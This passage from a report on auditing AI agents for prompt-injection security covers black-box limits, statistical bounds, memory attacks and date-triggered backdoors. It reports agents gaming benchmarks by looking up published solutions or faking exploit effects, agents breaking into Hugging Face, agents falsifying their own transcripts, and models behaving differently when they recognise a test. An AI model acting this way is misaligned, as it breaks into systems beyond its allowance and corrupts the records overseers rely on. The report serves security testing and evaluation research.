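A crossed design also treats the harness as one unit. If OpenCode is safer than Codex with the same model, the reason could be its prompts, its tools, or how soon it stops. To find out, a researcher has to change one component at a time, as Shi and colleagues did with the format of tool calls. The adapter for each harness can also affect the results.

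#### What each kind of user needs

B's builder needs parts of both approaches. The builder can change the rented model but may have no plans to change the framework. Running the two or three candidate models in B's own harness, with the same scenarios, would show how they compare there without testing any other harness. If the builder is also thinking of adding a list of allowed recipients, the test should cover each model with and without the list. With the list in place, the choice of model may no longer matter for attacks that send email but still matter for attacks that falsify a summary.

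A published ranking should list combinations of model and harness. Combinations can share a rank if their order changes when the tester resamples the scenarios. For the 30 injection cases in *AutoRedClaw*, Codex and Claude Code would then share a rank for security, and Codex would rank first for utility.

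## What a black-box test cannot show

Suppose a tester sends B 300 hostile emails, one per run, and the canary never reaches the forbidden address. This doesn't prove that B is secure, because 300 attacks are only a sample and an agent can do a lot that isn't visible from outside.

### No successes in 300 attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

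p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If B's true ASR were above 1%, 300 attacks in a row would fail less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3%, because it uses a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

The 1% bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If the tester ran 20 scenarios 15 times each, the 300 runs could provide as little evidence as 20 independent ones, which would raise the bound to 14%. When no attack succeeds, the tester can't tell from the results how alike the runs of one scenario are, and so can't tell where between 1% and 14% the bound should be.

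The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one in 10,000 of the emails the tester could have drawn would hijack B every time. A random sample of 300 would include none of these emails 97% of the time. An attacker who searches until they find one can then send it repeatedly with an ASR of 100%, which the 300 clean runs do not rule out.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that B meets its security requirement, 300 clean runs fail to reject it but don't confirm it, because a hypothesis test can't confirm its own presumption. If the presumption is that B's ASR is at least 1%, the same runs are just enough to reject it.

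The presumption also affects how much testing suppliers allow. If the shop presumes that C is secure, C's supplier benefits from allowing few tests, since a few runs rarely produce strong evidence of a problem. If the shop presumes that C is insecure, the supplier has a reason to offer test accounts and higher rate limits.

Some requirements concern the worst case rather than an average, for example that no email can ever make B leak a contract. Testing can disprove this with one successful attack, but however many attacks fail, it cannot prove it without assumptions about the emails nobody has tried.

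### Why an attack succeeded or failed

A test that scores only the outcome can credit an agent with something it didn't do. CAISI found examples when it searched the logs of its own agent evaluations with a model-based tool and checked the successful cases by hand. This late 2025 review covered capability tests, but many security tests also score only the outcome.

In the Cybench benchmark, agents break into practice systems or examine files to find a secret string. The challenges come from past competitions, and many have solutions posted online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up a published solution, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The strings were correct, so an outcome score would count these cases as evidence of hacking skill.

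CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit a specific software flaw by checking for an effect, such as a server that stops responding. Several models produced the required effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, overloaded one server with data.

Successful shortcuts were fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, though CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench challenge, and every guess was wrong. A score based only on outcomes would not record any of these attempts.

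The same confusion can arise in an injection test on A, because the repository's test suite may send the canary even if the model followed no malicious instruction. The tester can check this by running the test suite without A.

If B read the email but the attack failed, B's builder can find out what stopped it by running the same attacks on a test copy with the list of allowed recipients switched off. If the canary arrives only when the list is off, the list was blocking the attack. C's customers can't switch anything off, so they can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or a filter blocked it.

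Even a complete list of an agent's actions may not reveal its motive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used records of the agents' reasoning to infer that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

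### Actions without a visible effect

If a planted instruction gets A to open a password file but not to send the contents anywhere, the repository and the network destinations look the same as in a clean run. However, the password is now in A's prompt, which goes to the model's provider, and it may also be in a session log on the user's disk.

The tester can often detect such actions by recording more of the environment. The operating system on A's machine can log every file A opens. For C, the shop could supply a log of order lookups without revealing anything about C's model or code. It seems reasonable for a buyer to request such a log even when the supplier won't provide traces.

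A tester can also plant a decoy password for an account they own and watch for attempts to log in with it, but this won't detect an agent that has read the password and not used it yet.

### Memory and rare triggers

Some attacks take effect long after the agent reads them. For example, an email could ask B to remember that all future invoices should also go to an outside address. If B saves this as a note, nothing happens until the next invoice arrives. A tester who clears B's memory after each run would delete the note and record the attack as failed.

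Clearing the memory keeps the runs independent, so the tester should still do it in the main test. In a separate set of longer trials, the tester could leave the memory in place and follow each attack with several ordinary tasks, including one with an invoice. These trials take more time, and the tester has to guess which later task might trigger the attack.

An agent may also misbehave only under a rare condition, such as a certain date, sender or phrase. Such behavior is called a backdoor if someone built it in deliberately. No number of test runs in October will reveal a backdoor that works only in the last week of December.

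The tester can vary the clock, language and senders, but this covers only the triggers the tester thinks of. Cen and Alur suggest choosing each new input based on earlier results, which makes a test more likely to find a problem. That should help if the agent behaves slightly oddly as the input gets closer to the trigger, but it won't help much if the agent behaves normally until the exact phrase appears.

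### Whether the agent recognised the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If B behaves differently when it recognises a test, its ASR may not reliably predict what it will do in the office.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They asked each model to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. One question was whether the conversation was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. Because different questions worked best for different models, they selected up to five for each model from a pool of 20.

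The main measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones, so the problem may be growing.

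These scores show that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they notice one unprompted or that noticing changes what they do. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on unprompted awareness, which assumes that the models answered honestly. The real transcripts also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested could bias an injection test in either direction. B might refuse to send a random string to a stranger because the request looks like a test. Or it might send the string because the string looks harmless, even though it would refuse to send a real contract. Canary strings like this one make it easy to verify that an injection succeeded, but they may also help the agent recognise the test.

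*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests that small changes to formatting, metadata or surrounding documents may shift a model's behaviour. A tester can partly address this by running each scenario in two versions, for example one with an obviously random canary in a nearly empty mailbox and one with a unique but realistic invoice number in a mailbox full of ordinary correspondence. If the attack success rates differ, B may be reacting to signs of a test, or one email may simply be more convincing. If the rates are the same, B may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

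Researchers with access to a model's internals can run a cleaner experiment because they can change its awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model, by adding a pattern to its activations that made it more or less likely to treat a prompt as a test. The researchers ran 55 safety-test prompts 500 times each at every setting and recorded whether the model refused. The study's main claim is that a model's compliance depends on whether it treats the test as one of capabilities or safety.

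This experiment used one model, and the researchers chose the prompts that had produced the most awareness. Their strongest setting also occasionally made the model respond as though it were supposed to run an evaluation itself. But the method can help show whether awareness causes a change in behaviour, which is very hard to establish from outside.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that different benchmarks measure different aspects of awareness. A tester who claims that B's model "can't tell it is being tested" should therefore say how they measured this.

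### Changes to the system under test

C's supplier could switch to a cheaper model overnight without telling anyone, and the old test result would no longer apply.

The tester can repeat a small set of ordinary tasks and attacks every week and compare the results. This would detect a large change, such as C starting to obey instructions it used to ignore, but smaller changes are harder to spot. If C's attack success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the expected number of successes in 20 runs each week would rise only from two to four, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

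A supplier could solve most of this problem by keeping the tested version available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends this because it lets other testers replicate a result. It also notes that a model may change significantly between evaluation and release, so the results of even a careful pre-release test may not apply to the product customers get.

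### Weaknesses that only internals reveal

A tester with only black-box access has to search for attacks by trying different texts. With the model's weights, a program can calculate gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. Casper and colleagues explain that gradient-guided programs are particularly good at producing attacks that look like gibberish to people. A tester who writes convincing emails by hand would almost certainly never find one.

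Researchers can also attack a model by altering its internal activations directly. Nobody could do this to B by email, but if a model stays safe under such interference, that is stronger evidence about its worst-case behavior. Most of the evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from image models, so it may not apply well to agents.

Testers can partly remedy this by developing an attack on an open model, where they have full access, and trying it on the closed agent. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. If the attack fails, however, the closed agent's model may be robust, or it may only differ from the open one.

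B's owner could argue that a weakness visible only in the model's internals matters little, because real attackers can't see them either. This is fair for closed models, except that attacks developed on other models may transfer to them. The argument is weaker for C, because its undisclosed model could be an open one. An attacker who guessed which model it was could study its weights, while the official tester could only use the chat interface.

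### The case that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues combine several of these problems into an argument that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Its premises are roughly as follows:

1. AI systems accept far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to choose the inputs that seem most relevant, which has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, backdoors and other unusual failures.
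2. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't guarantee that none does without further assumptions.
3. The results depend on the auditor's choice of queries. A developer who knows what the test contains can also change the system's answers to those queries and leave the underlying flaw in place.
4. Auditors can't study the parts of the system separately, for example an input filter and the model behind it.
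5. Black-box tests offer little help in explaining or fixing a failure. Models often give inaccurate explanations of their own behaviour, and training a model on the examples it failed may not fix the cause.
6. Access to internals allows stronger attacks and direct study of what the model represents. It also allows fine-tuning (further training), which can bring out harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed. Code, training data and the developer's own test results help auditors decide what to test and trace problems to their source.
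7. Developers can manage the risk of leaks. They can let auditors run programs on the model without copying its weights, host them on site as nuclear facilities host inspectors, or bind them with confidentiality agreements.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should have deeper access when an audit needs close scrutiny, and should always report what access they had.

The claim that a finite test can't rule out failures is hard to dispute, as the 300 clean runs on B illustrate. The benefits of studying a model's internals are less certain. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text than on images, that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that analyzing a large model thoroughly is still an unsolved problem.

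Their argument also concerns AI systems in general, but an agent's weaknesses are often in its harness. If a harness runs a planted command without calling the model, studying the model's weights won't reveal the fault, but reading the harness code might. For agents, access to source code may often be more useful than access to weights, and it probably carries less risk.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

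Cen and Alur compare four things that a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. Models built with the same data, procedure or design can still behave differently. Only the trained model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, so auditors must at least be able to query it. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components.

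They list several advantages of black-box access. It exposes few trade secrets and little private data, and auditors can use it to try situations that haven't yet occurred. It also works across designs, because an auditor can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. This last condition is why A, B and C need adapters.

Cen and Alur also argue that black-box audits work better on AI systems than on people. Testing a company's hiring managers would take a lot of their time, and they could hide their real preferences. An AI system can answer the same question thousands of times, and Cen and Alur write that the results are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice.

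That guarantee is the weakest part of their case. If a model can recognise a test, it may be able to behave differently during one, like the hiring managers. The evidence on evaluation awareness doesn't show that this often happens in injection tests, but it does mean that testers can't assume a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, and that it may not provide what an injured person needs for a legal claim. But they argue that auditors often don't need to examine the whole development process, and that the same audit has to work for many systems.

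The main disagreement is over how much additional access is justified, which depends on the claim being tested. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires companies to measure how often automated hiring tools select people from different groups. They doubt that this requires more than black-box access, because the law concerns rates of outcomes. An ASR for a defined set of attacks is also a rate, so black-box access is usually enough to estimate it. Casper and colleagues' argument for more access is much stronger for a claim that no attacker can make B leak a contract, because that claim concerns the worst case.

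### What has changed since 2024

Later work has partly answered the question of how much access an audit needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (which shares an author, Casper, with the 2024 paper) proposes three levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it:

- Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
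- Partial access to internals with substantial information would suit a release with significantly better capabilities.
- Full access with comprehensive information would suit a model with a major jump in capabilities, particularly if the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

The paper is about dangerous capabilities, so these levels don't directly determine what an injection test needs. A minor update to B's model could still matter a lot if it made B more likely to follow instructions in emails.

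The length of access also limits what evaluators can test. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations, but the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or rerun those that failed.

Like Casper and colleagues, the paper says companies can probably manage the security risks. But it says tools for studying a model without exposing it must become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

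Outside access has improved less than the proposals for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to model internals, source code and training data as highly limited. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigators to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI did give outside researchers unusually detailed records of the incident, but The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company set the terms and limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode.

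Neither of the 2024 papers measures how many more weaknesses deeper access would find in a complete agent. Measuring this would require two teams of similar skill to test the same agent, one with black-box access and one with deeper access. The result might well differ between A and B.

### What each level of access adds and costs

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves unknown | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
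| Documentation | Intended tools, permissions and defences | Whether the defences exist and work | Little effort, but reliance on the supplier |
| Black-box | Behaviour of the running agent | Causes, blocked attempts and unseen actions | Test accounts, computing and many runs |
| Traces | Which text the agent read, what it attempted and what the harness blocked | Unrecorded reasoning and behaviour in untested situations | Exposure of private data, and time to review long logs |
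| Harness code | Filters, automatic actions and rules for rare cases | How the model will respond | Exposure of trade secrets, and time from skilled reviewers |
| Model internals | Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and experiments on test awareness | Faults in the harness, and much of the model's processing | Risk of leaking the model, and staff time to provide secure access |

Even fairly limited access to internals has risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its size and design. B's builder, who rents a model, usually can't buy this access at any price, but can record traces for almost nothing.

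#### The limits of documentation

Documentation can save a tester a lot of work. If C's supplier states that C can send email only to the address on the order, the tester knows to check that claim first. But suppliers often publish little evidence for their claims.

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a 2026 survey of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, found that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that sandboxing and similar isolation, which do most to limit the damage from an attack, were among the hardest defences to verify.

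The 83% doesn't mean these defences fail. AIRQ counts a defence as independently verified if public sources provide evidence for it, so an excellent defence described only in a supplier's confidential documents would count as unverified. A verified defence may also be switched off in the version a customer uses. AIRQ found that a platform's scores could differ widely between configurations, and it recommends scoring each platform both as the supplier ships it and as the customer sets it up.

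#### The limits of traces

Traces reveal many things that a black-box test can't, but they may be incomplete. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how agents behave when breaking a rule would help them finish a task, searched 1,680 runs for signs that the agent had recognised a test. The search covered the agents' replies and readable summaries of their reasoning, but not encrypted reasoning or awareness that a model never put into words. Most matches for the broader search terms were false alarms, such as an agent discussing an "evaluator" that was part of its task.

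An agent with enough access can also alter its own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Another problem is that people may not have time to read long traces. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

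A tester with traces should therefore keep using canaries and monitored addresses. If B's trace contains no outgoing email but the canary arrives at the tester's mail server, the trace is incomplete. If the trace shows that B sent the email but nothing arrives, the tester can check for a block or a delivery failure before counting the attack as a success.
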